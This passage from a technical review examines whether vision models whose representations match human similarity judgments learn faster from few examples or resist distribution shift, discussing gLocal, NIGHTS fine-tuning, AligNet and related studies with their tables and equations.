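| Training first on the larger ImageNet-21k or 22k | Rises | Rises |
| Making a Swin Transformer larger | Rises | Rises |
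| Making a ResNet deeper | Rises | Doesn't rise |
| Making a ResNet-RS deeper | Doesn't rise | Rises |
| Adding batch normalisation to VGG (rescaling activations during training) | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Pruning an EfficientNet (removing some of its connections) | Falls slightly | Stays the same |

Alignment and learning rise together in the first three rows, but good training could have caused both, since each of those changes gives the model more information or more capacity to use it. Some distilled models also had more data. For example, eight of the EfficientNets learned from a teacher network's labels for about 300 million extra pictures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the pictures.

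In the other four rows, alignment and learning do not improve together. A deeper ResNet becomes more human-like without learning faster, which counts against the view that alignment itself helps. The U-shaped curve could explain these results if ResNets sit near the bottom, where the curve is flat, and VGG sits on the left arm, where learning improves as alignment falls. But a U-shaped curve is consistent with a rise, a fall or no change in learning, so these cases can't test it unless we know in advance where its bottom lies.

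### Later evidence on the U

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the analysis on a new set of models to check whether the U-shape holds.

In the most similar study, Demircan and colleagues measured how well the representations of 86 models predicted people's choices as they learned a rule. Models' scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.35 with their agreement with the Peterson ratings, the human data used for the 491 models. The correlation with agreement with the THINGS choices was higher, at 0.54, partly because the tasks were based on THINGS. The Peterson ratings are thus only a moderate guide to which models generalise as people do. The study didn't test for a U-shaped relationship, and it measured how well models predicted people's choices, not how well they learned.

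*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) offers a hint about the right arm of the curve. In the study, 480 people learned from simulated teachers, and they were generally more accurate when the teacher's representations were more closely aligned with theirs.

### Does alignment make models more robust?

The theory predicts that robustness to adversarial examples should rise steadily with alignment. On ImageNet-A, however, the least aligned group did better than the group with average alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that counting right and wrong labels is too crude a measure of disagreement with people, and that this makes the U-shaped effect reappear. Still, plain alignment predicted accuracy there better than z² did, as the theory predicts.

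ImageNet-A contains natural photographs, so it does not test robustness to deliberate attacks, which change a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models against such attacks at three strengths and compared the results with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of tests of how closely models resemble biological vision. Average resemblance to recordings from primate visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness. Average resemblance to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant link with robustness under the stronger ones.

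Average performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising low-contrast pictures, explained up to 27% of the variation in robustness. General competence with difficult pictures therefore predicted robustness better than resemblance to people or monkeys did. A few individual benchmarks predicted it much better than the averages did, especially those that test whether a model relies on an object's texture or shape. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks. These results fit the view that particular human traits matter more than human-likeness in general.

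Conversely, models can be robust without sharing people's categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might label a picture a lion, for example, and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

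Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50% because when two models give opposite answers to a two-way choice, one of them must match the person. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is real, but it is probably larger on these pictures, which were designed to divide models, than it would be on ordinary photographs.

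### Sufficient but not necessary?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths call human alignment "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data and for robustness. The BEiT models show that it isn't necessary. In a later summary, Sucholutsky and Griffiths write that models must be highly aligned or highly misaligned to perform best. This claim goes beyond the data, because the least aligned groups never did as well as the most aligned ones and may not be misaligned in the theorem's sense.

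The evidence that alignment is "sufficient" is that the most aligned models performed best in every experiment. But those models were also good in other ways, and about 80% of the variance in one-shot learning remained unexplained. If alignment were sufficient, an otherwise weak model with very human-like representations should still learn quickly.

Such models, or models close to them, now exist. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet pictures, replacing the 1,000 classes with 2 to 64 broad ones. To make eight classes, they took the three directions along which an existing network's representations varied most and split the pictures in half along each. Each picture's label carried at most three bits of information. They changed nothing else about the training.

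Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched people's THINGS judgments much better than the same networks trained on all 1,000. These coarsely trained networks also beat CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more pictures. Many of the coarsely trained networks used a design like AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

These networks would be a good test of whether high alignment is enough for learning from few examples. A network trained only to separate eight broad groups may place animals and vehicles as people do but have learned little about what distinguishes a beaver from an otter, which are both CIFAR-100 classes. It would be strong evidence for the claim if the network still learned such classes from one example as well as CLIP does, whereas learning them badly would show that high alignment is not enough.

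The left arm of the U also matters in practice, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment is impractical, developers may get better results by "avoiding alignment altogether". That advice would work only if low alignment itself helped the BEiT models to learn. If their training data was responsible, making another model less human-like would not help.

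## What happens when representations are made more human-like on purpose

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested whether human-likeness itself helps a model learn. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, they moved the representations of eight trained vision models closer to people's and measured how well the models then learned new classes from a few examples.

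There was reason to expect a gain, because the THINGS odd-one-out choices contain information about global structure (how distant categories are placed relative to each other), and ImageNet and CLIP training put few constraints on it. A network trained on ImageNet has to keep its 1,000 classes apart, but it doesn't have to place tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. CLIP's training brings each picture close to its caption and pushes it away from other captions. Once a group of pictures is far from everything else, its exact position hardly affects the training score.

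### How the gLocal transform works

The researchers left each model unchanged and added a linear map after it, which turns a picture's representation x into Wx + b. For the larger CLIP models, x is a list of 768 numbers, W is a 768 × 768 table of weights, and b is a list of 768 numbers added to every picture's representation.

To choose W and b, they needed a measure of how well the new representations predict people's choices. Let S(i, j) be the dot product of the new representations of pictures i and j. For a triplet i, j, k, the predicted probability that people find i and j most alike, and so reject k, is

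p = exp(S(i, j)) / [exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k))]

The alignment loss, L_global, is the average of −log p over people's choices. Suppose S is 0.7 for lemon and orange, 0.8 for lemon and tennis ball, and 0.5 for orange and tennis ball. The predicted probability that people reject the tennis ball is 0.34, and if they reject it, the loss is 1.07. A map that changed the three values to 2, 1 and 0.5 would raise the probability to 0.63 and cut the loss to 0.46.

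The simplest map, which the researchers call the naive transform, minimises

L_global + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how much that sum counts. The penalty stops the map from fitting quirks in the training choices, but it also pulls every weight towards zero. The features that distinguish an otter from a warthog rarely help to predict which of three random objects people will reject, so the map can shrink those features to almost nothing. The 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues used a similar map to raise models' alignment scores.

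A second version, the global transform, has a different penalty:

L_global + λ‖W − cI‖²

I is the identity map, which leaves every picture where it is, and c is the average weight on W's diagonal. Multiplying by c only enlarges or shrinks the whole space. The penalty now pulls the map towards the model's original layout, so features that don't affect the human choices tend to remain.

The gLocal transform (short for global-local) adds a loss that protects nearest neighbours. For each picture i in ImageNet's training set, the researchers turned its original similarities to all the other pictures into probabilities:

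P(i, j) = exp(S*(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(S*(i, k)/τ), summed over every picture k except i

S* is the cosine similarity before the map, and the temperature τ controls how much the closest pictures dominate. If two pictures have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to a third, the closer one gets 2.7 times the other's probability when τ is 0.1, but only 1.1 times when τ is 1. Q(i, j) is the same probability computed after the map. The local loss, L_local, is the average of −P(i, j) log Q(i, j) over all pairs, which is lowest when every picture keeps the neighbours it had. The full objective is

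(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching people and preserving neighbours. The researchers picked the values of α and λ that best predicted human choices. They didn't adjust them to improve few-shot learning, so such tuning can't explain a gain there.

### Equal alignment, opposite results

The difference between the naive and gLocal transforms is the most informative result. The table shows it for CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model trained on WIT, OpenAI's collection of captioned pictures. The few-shot score is an average over six tests with five labelled pictures per class.

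| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Correlation with the ratings of Peterson and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

Both maps made the model more human-like by the same amount, but the naive map lowered its few-shot accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by 2. In two other CLIP models, the naive map lowered accuracy by 12 and 20 points, and gLocal raised it by 2 and 1.

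A high alignment score is therefore not enough for fast learning. The two maps also tie on the ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues, the same human data that Sucholutsky and Griffiths used to score 491 models. Such a comparison would score the two versions of this model as equally human-like, so it couldn't explain why one learns so much better.

The difference lies in local structure. Across ImageNet's validation pictures, the naive map preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2%, compared with 76.3% for gLocal. Some of the pairs that moved most illustrate this. In the original model, the cosine distance (where 0 means that two representations point in the same direction) was 0.29 between a cat and a traffic light and 0.31 between an otter and a warthog. gLocal increased these distances to 0.98 and 0.38. The naive map moved the cat and the traffic light even farther apart, but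 it brought the otter and the warthog to within 0.006 of each other, so a learner with five examples of each animal would struggle to tell them apart.

The gain from gLocal is good evidence that changing a representation's layout can cause faster learning. The model had the same architecture and pretraining before and after the map was applied, so neither can explain the difference. The map also adds no information about any picture, since it only mixes numbers the model had already computed. Instead, it changes which classifier the few-shot learner arrives at. Five examples of each of 13 classes make only 65 labelled points in a space with 768 dimensions, and many classifiers fit them perfectly. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights tends to produce classifiers that rely on the directions in which pictures differ most. The map stretches the directions that matter to people,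 so the learner relies more on those. This is the inductive bias that the kernel theory describes, and it should matter less as labels accumulate. Consistent with this, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest benefits when there were few examples.

However, few-shot accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, a small gain for such a large change in alignment. On THINGS, gLocal closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the original model's score and the noise ceiling of about 68%, which is the best score one could expect.

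The neighbour-preserving loss also contributed little. The global transform, which lacks it, reached 69.92% on the same few-shot tests. In the other three CLIP models, gLocal beat the global transform by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Pulling the map towards the original layout was enough to avoid most of the naive map's damage.

### Broad categories gain the most

The results behind the average vary widely between tests. Two of the tests, Entity-13 and Entity-30, group ImageNet classes into 13 and 30 broad categories. The learner trains on some members of each category and is tested on others. For example, it might see coats and scarves labelled as garments, then have to recognise a hat as a garment. The table shows how many points of accuracy gLocal added or removed for two CLIP models and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures.

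| Few-shot test | CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | +6.6 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| Entity-30 | +3.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 categories | +1.5 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | +0.8 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | +1.3 | +1.0 | −2.9 |
| DTD (textures) | +0.4 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

The gains are largest when the learner must generalise across a broad category, as expected if they come from global structure. They shrink or disappear on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and on textures. People's choices among random objects provide little information about either.

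This pattern also makes the result less surprising, because the odd-one-out choices and the tests with the largest gains both concern broad categories. The human judgments may have helped mainly by giving the model information about which kinds of things belong together before it saw any labels. That benefit extended to pictures and objects that were not in THINGS, but it is narrower than a general ability to learn quickly.

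Models trained only on ImageNet gained almost nothing overall. Averaged over the six tests, ResNet-50 improved by 0.6 points, while AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 lost between 1.5 and 2.9. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a linear map can help only if the model already represents the concepts people use, and that ImageNet models may lack some of them. Their 2022 study supports this explanation. Food and animals were easy to recover from models' representations, but the match with people was weak for sports-related and royal objects, especially in ImageNet models.

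The benefit also depends on the learning method. Tip-Adapter, a few-shot learning method for CLIP, combines the names of the classes with the stored examples. With Tip-Adapter, gLocal raised the WIT model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 45.8% to 64.5%. But ordinary logistic regression on the original representations had reached 72.2%, so much of the gain may come from compensating for fixed settings in Tip-Adapter that suited this model badly. For a CLIP model trained on a smaller LAION collection, adding gLocal to Tip-Adapter lowered accuracy on all six tests.

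### Detecting what doesn't belong

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested anomaly detection, where a system sees only examples of one normal class and must flag anything else. They scored each new picture by its average cosine distance from its five nearest normal examples. This test uses distances directly, with no trained classifier that could compensate for a poor layout.

Performance here is the chance that an anomalous picture scores higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 50%. For the WIT model, gLocal raised the average over ten tests from 90.2% to 95.2%. The largest gain, from 73.7% to 87.1%, was on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the normal examples and the normal test pictures come from different subclasses. If the normal class is large carnivores, for example, the system might be given bears, leopards and lions as examples and then have to accept tigers and wolves as normal.

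The naive map also helped this model, unlike in few-shot learning, and raised its average to 92.8%. Merging the representations of otters and warthogs does little harm when the task is to recognise that a lorry is not an animal. The same change to a representation can help with one task and badly hurt another. ImageNet models again did not benefit, and ResNet-50's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7% to 89.7%.

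### Reversing the human choices

The researchers tested whether any adjustment fitted to the THINGS pictures would have helped, whatever people had chosen. They replaced the human answer in every triplet with one of the other two objects, chosen at random. If the person had picked the tennis ball as the odd one out, the new answer was the lemon or the orange. They then fitted gLocal to these new answers in the same way as before.

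With the reversed choices, few-shot learning and anomaly detection across the CLIP models were slightly worse than with the original representations and much worse than with the real human choices. Setting α to 1, which removes the human choices from the objective, also gave no improvement. The gains therefore depend on what the choices contain, not just on adding a map.

The result also doesn't support the idea that deliberately making a model less human-like helps it learn, although the U-shaped curve among the 491 models might suggest that it does.

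But reversed choices are a weak comparison because they are wrong by design. They put lemons with tennis balls and apart from oranges, which would harm almost any learner. A stronger test would use sensible similarities from a source other than people, such as another model or a dictionary's hierarchy of categories. If these helped as much, the benefit would come from good global structure in general. This is plausible because Mehta and Bonner obtained highly human-like models without human judgments, using broad classes derived from other networks or even from raw pixels.

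### Training on how pictures look

People can also judge pictures by how they look rather than what they show. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such judgments makes vision models more useful in general. It used NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. Each triplet has a reference and two variations with roughly the same content but a different pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People picked the variation that looked more like the reference, and the collection includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

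The training loss for each triplet is

max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where d_chosen is the cosine distance from the reference to the variation that people picked, and d_other is the distance to the other one. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the loss is 0.03, and it reaches zero once the picked variation is closer by at least 0.05. The researchers trained a small set of weights added throughout the network, a technique called LoRA. This can change how the network processes a picture, which a map placed after the network can't do.

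They compared several models, including CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, before and after this training. For most tasks, they froze each model and used its representations directly or with a simple classifier on top.

| Task | After training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | Better in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Finding the same garment in shop photographs | Better for all six models |
| Marking which object each part of a picture belongs to (segmentation) | Better in 16 of 20 comparisons |
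| Estimating depth | Better in 27 of 36 comparisons |
| Choosing labelled examples for another model | Better on all four datasets |
| Classifying natural photographs | Mostly worse |

Some of the gains were large. CLIP's average counting error on simple computer-generated scenes fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81. Its first match was correct for 8.6% of garments, up from 4.6%.

The test with labelled examples is the closest to few-shot learning. For each new picture, a vision model found the three most similar labelled pictures, and the researchers gave these to OpenFlamingo, a model that handles both images and text, to classify the new picture. OpenFlamingo did better with examples chosen by the versions of the vision model trained on NIGHTS, even for retinal scans and scenes from a computer game. Here, a more human-like representation helped another system learn from three examples by finding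 more informative ones.

By contrast, accuracy on ordinary classification often fell for natural photographs, including collections of flower species and pet breeds. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the training blurs fine distinctions between categories that look alike. Two photographs of different dog breeds in the same pose may look more similar than two of the same breed in different poses, so a model that learns to judge overall appearance may become worse at telling breeds apart.

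### Which judgments, and how much training

Sundaram and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have had the same effect by repeating the procedure with equal numbers of triplets from three other sources: BAPPS (distorted patches), THINGS, and ImageNet labels. Each ImageNet triplet had two pictures from one class and one from another.

Training on NIGHTS gave the largest improvements in counting and garment retrieval. Training on BAPPS or ImageNet triplets changed performance little, and training on THINGS made it worse overall. NIGHTS also gave the best results on segmentation and depth estimation. But on a set of classification tasks, the original model usually beat every trained version.

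These controls show that extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. They don't fully isolate the effect of the human judgments, because the pictures also differ between sources. Many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, which Sundaram and colleagues think may explain the improvement in counting.

gLocal improved few-shot learning with the same human choices from THINGS that gave Sundaram and colleagues a poor result, likely for two reasons. Their loss had no term that pulled the model back towards its original layout, so training on THINGS could have damaged local structure much as the naive map did. The tasks also differed. Knowing that otters and warthogs are both animals helps a learner to recognise animals in general, but not to count them or find a particular coat.

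The amount of training also matters. A little training on NIGHTS sharply improved garment retrieval. Performance began to fall after about 1,000 steps but stayed above the original level. This fits the gLocal result, where the best version moved part of the way towards human-like representations and kept much of the model's original ones.

Later methods have aimed at other kinds of human-likeness. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes the neural harmonizer, which trains networks to rely on the same features of a picture as people do while keeping their accuracy. AligNet is a method for giving vision models a human-like organisation of concepts. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that it had only very small effects on judgments of distorted patches, which fits the weak links between different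 kinds of human-likeness.

### Starting with human judgments

If human judgments damage fine distinctions when used after pretraining, it might be better to use them before. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, first trained the image half of a new CLIP model on NIGHTS, which took about half an hour. They then trained the whole model in the usual way on 15 million captioned pictures. For comparison, they trained an identical model on the same data from a random starting point.

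Both models were tested on zero-shot classification, in which a model gets no labelled examples and picks the class name that best matches each picture. The model that started with human judgments did better on 23 of 29 datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. Its ImageNet accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 15.1% for the other model. It also scored 8.0 points higher on flowers and 5.6 points higher on pets, the kinds of classes on which Sundaram and colleagues saw losses. The two studies used different tests, but one possible explanation is that the later training on captions taught the model fine distinctions that are missing from NIGHTS.

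When Hu and colleagues instead trained the comparison model on NIGHTS after pretraining, its zero-shot accuracy fell almost to chance. Given a picture, it ranked a correct caption first only 1.3% of the time, down from 14.2%. Its picture representations may still have been useful. The researchers changed only the image half of the model, so the picture representations may no longer have matched those of the captions. Sundaram and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their tests by using picture representations without any text.

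The gains from starting with human judgments are hard to attribute to human-likeness. The only comparison was with models that started from random weights, and any sensible training on images might improve on that. The improvements were largest on datasets whose objects overlap with those in NIGHTS, so familiarity with the objects may have contributed. Hu and colleagues also note that random starting weights alone can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, which is as large as the difference they found. A convincing test would repeat both conditions with several random starts and add a model first trained on the same images with judgments that don't come from people.

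### Teaching language models the reasons for human choices

Researchers have begun to make similar changes to language models that also handle images. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to teach such models both people's choices and the likely reasons for them. They started from the 66 numbers that Hebart and colleagues had derived for each THINGS object, which stand for properties such as being metallic or related to food. For each triplet, they removed one property at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They treated the property whose removal changed that probability most as the reason for the choice.

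Another language model then wrote a short explanation based on that property, and the researchers trained three sizes of the model Qwen3-VL on 80,000 triplets with these explanations. They also mixed in about 229,000 examples of general tasks, such as describing pictures and reading text in them, to preserve the models' other skills.

The table compares the models before and after training. MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, and MMBench tests a range of everyday visual skills. The odd-one-out scores before training are for models told to reason step by step.

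| Model size (parameters) | Odd-one-out accuracy | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

All three models became more human-like and better at academic questions, but two of them got worse at everyday visual skills. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 49.4% on spatial relationships but rose from 67% to 75% on reasoning about physical properties. E and colleagues describe the losses as a slight drawback of alignment.

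The human judgments may not have caused either the gains or the losses. They made up only about a quarter of the training examples, and the benchmark comparison is with models that had none of the extra training. The largest model also gained the least in odd-one-out accuracy but had both the biggest rise on MMMU and the biggest fall on MMBench. If closeness to people caused these changes, we would expect the largest changes where closeness increased most. Testing a version trained only on the general examples would separate the effect of the human judgments from that of the other training.

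The explanations did help with matching people's choices. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model, agreed with people on 56.6% of triplets before training, 56.2% after training on the choices alone and 59.3% after training on choices with explanations. The explanations helped even though many were poor. For example, people picked the corset as the odd one out from a corset, bacon and a piggy bank. The explanation given was that the other two relate to food, because the savings in a piggy bank could buy bacon. Another AI model checked a sample of the explanations and judged only 55% to be free of such forced connections.

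E and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on a very large dataset of human behaviour in psychology experiments. It agreed with people on 52.0% of triplets, less than any of the three Qwen3-VL models after training. Training a model to predict human behaviour across many experiments therefore doesn't guarantee that it will closely match people's similarity judgments.

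### Alignment to brain data

Researchers can also use brain recordings to make a model more human-like or to check whether it has become more human-like. Hu and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who trained CLIP on the 66 THINGS properties and found that it matched both human judgments and brain responses better afterward. Training CLIP on brain data can also adapt its representations to one person's brain.

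E and colleagues found a similar link between behaviour and the brain. They compared their smallest Qwen3-VL model with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. After the model was trained on the odd-one-out choices and the general tasks, its pattern of similarities between pictures was closer to the brain's in all four people, including in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The training used no brain data, so this is independent evidence that the model's internal representations changed along with its answers. The brain maps don't show where the match got worse, because the researchers regarded decreases as negligible noise and set them all to almost zero before drawing the maps.

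Models trained on human judgments can also be useful to neuroscientists. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* found that they make it easier to work out from brain activity what a person is seeing. This benefit comes from resemblance itself, because decoding depends on a match between the model and the brain. It doesn't show that a model closer to the brain would learn a new class from fewer examples. Hu and colleagues propose training a model on brain recordings as well as human judgments before pretraining, which would make it possible to test directly whether it does.

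## How much of the gain comes from the human judgments themselves

The gLocal study had no comparison using sensible similarities from a non-human source. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, includes one. It introduces AligNet, a method for retraining large vision models on millions of artificial odd-one-out choices that imitate people's. The retrained models got better at learning new classes from one example, but most of that improvement also appeared when the researchers left out the human judgments.

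### How AligNet works

The simplest approach would be to retrain a model directly on the THINGS choices. There are millions of these, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that a powerful model soon overfits such a small set and forgets many of its earlier skills. When the researchers tried this with two models and many training settings, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet almost always fell below the original model's. Even on THINGS, models retrained this way agreed with people less than models retrained with AligNet did.

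AligNet therefore uses a teacher model to extend the human judgments to new pictures. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a Google model that learned from captioned pictures. The researchers froze it and fitted a linear map from its representations to the THINGS choices. A penalty keeps the map close to the original layout, much as in gLocal.

The main change from gLocal is what the map has to predict. gLocal predicts the one object that a person rejected. For AligNet, the researchers first used a statistical model of the THINGS choices, called VICE, to estimate how people would divide among the three options. The map then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

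Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the estimated share of people who would reject an object, q is the teacher's probability of rejecting it, and the sum is over the three objects.

One of Lampinen and Greff's examples asks which of a fox, a starfish and a cat is the odd one out. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as texture and background colour. Suppose 80% of people would pick the starfish, 10% the cat and 10% the fox. A model that gives the starfish a probability of 30%, the cat 60% and the fox 10% has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives the starfish 98% and the others 1% each still has a loss of 0.30, because it is more certain than people are. Training therefore teaches the map to match how divided people are, as well as which answer they pick most often. The map raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from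 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

The researchers then ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures through the teacher and sorted the resulting representations into 500 clusters. They made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

Finally, they trained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. The student's loss is

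average of Σ p log(p/s) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is now the teacher's probability and s is the student's. θ stands for all the student's weights and θ₀ for their values before this training, so the second term discourages the student from abandoning what it already knows. The researchers divided the student's similarities by a temperature of 100 before turning them into probabilities. Similarities of 300, 200 and 100 would otherwise give the closest pair a probability of almost 1. After the division, the three pairs get 67%, 24% and 9%.

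gLocal adds a map after a frozen model, but AligNet changes weights throughout the network. Its students included three sizes of ImageNet classifier (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), two models that had learned from pictures alone (DINOv1 and DINOv2) and two that had learned from pictures and text (SigLIP and CapPa). The original ViT-B placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed them near other animals, so a learner that sees one lizard with the label "animal" has better neighbours to extend the label to.

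### Agreement with people at three levels

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out choices called Levels. They analysed answers from 473 people, each of whom saw 330 triplets of ImageNet pictures. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people answered each triplet.

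The table gives the share of triplets on which each model agreed with the most popular human answer. The column for people shows how often one person agreed with the most popular answer among the others who saw the same triplet.

| Triplets | People | Seven students before AligNet | Seven students after AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.3% |
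| Fine | 65.9% | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 61.3% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.9% |

The students' coarse scores are higher than the human figure because a group's most popular answer varies less than one person's answer. A model that reliably predicts the popular answer can score higher than a typical person on this test without being more human-like than people.

Six of the seven students also improved on fine triplets, and the seventh, DINOv1, stayed the same. The improvement is surprising because THINGS has only one picture of each object, so it has no information on how people compare two pictures of the same thing. The researchers suggest that the broad structure from the human judgments combined with the fine structure already in the teacher.

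Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's most capable general-purpose models in 2025, did worse on coarse triplets than every student. The smallest student has 22 million parameters and can't hold a conversation or describe a picture, yet it scored 67.1%. So close agreement with people about broad categories doesn't require general ability. But the two are related, since the less capable Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 55.0%. On fine triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven students.

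The comparison with Gemini is also inexact. Gemini received the three pictures one after another and answered in words, whereas the students' answers came directly from similarities between representations. Gemini's score may therefore partly reflect how it interpreted the question.

### Model uncertainty and human response times

The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer, because people tend to be slower when they are unsure. The median time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 seconds for fine ones and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones. They compared these times with each model's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy:

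H = −Σ q log q

If a model gives the three options 90%, 5% and 5%, H is 0.39. If it gives each a third, H reaches its maximum of 1.10.

On coarse triplets, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times (correlations of −0.01 to 0.18). After AligNet, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51. The training didn't use response times, so this is evidence that the models learned something about which comparisons people find hard. Disagreement among the five people correlated with response times at 0.33 on coarse triplets, though five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement.

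Here the human judgments clearly mattered. When the teacher had not been fitted to human choices, its students' uncertainty correlated more weakly with people's response times, for every model and all three kinds of triplet. For DINOv2, training with that teacher made the correlations lower than before training. A model that is uncertain about the same things as people might be easier to work with, because a person could anticipate when to check its answers, but these experiments didn't test that.

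### Learning from one example

The researchers tested learning by freezing each model and training a linear probe on one labelled example per class. They used ten collections of pictures, including ones of birds, flowers, pet breeds and scenes. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and collection. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. The researchers think larger networks have more capacity to learn the new structure. The gains for ViT-B and ViT-L are well above the roughly two points that gLocal added to CLIP models, though the two studies used different models and tests.

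AligNet also helped with distribution shift. The four BREEDS tests, which include Entity-13 and Entity-30, ask a probe to recognise new members of a category, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. AligNet improved accuracy on all four. ViT-B gained the most, and its accuracy more than doubled in one case. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most models misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

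The results were mixed for corrupted and stylised pictures. Across the models, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on pictures that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted and by 1.4 points on artworks such as paintings and sculptures, but the SigLIP models became slightly worse on both. The researchers conclude that AligNet gives models clearer concepts but doesn't help when the difficulty comes from corruption or artistic style.

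Lampinen and Greff present these results as evidence that making models more human-aligned makes them "better vision models overall". But the improvement could instead come from the teacher's broader training. The teacher was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, while some of the students were trained only on ImageNet. A student that copies the teacher's similarities also picks up some of its knowledge of the visual world, whether or not those similarities are human-like.

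### The same training without human judgments

To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the procedure without the linear map, a version they call UnAligNet. The teacher was then the original SigLIP model, so neither the clusters nor the probabilities contained any information from the THINGS choices. The table shows how both versions affected the students' agreement with people on THINGS, where guessing scores 33.3%.

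| Student | Original | After UnAligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 34.8% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |

For the two ImageNet classifiers, about half of the rise in agreement came without human judgments. For the other four students, the human judgments produced at least 70% of the rise.

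In one-shot learning, by contrast, the gap between AligNet and UnAligNet was much smaller than the gap between AligNet and the original models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* therefore attributes the few-shot improvements "in large part" to the teacher model and the distillation method.

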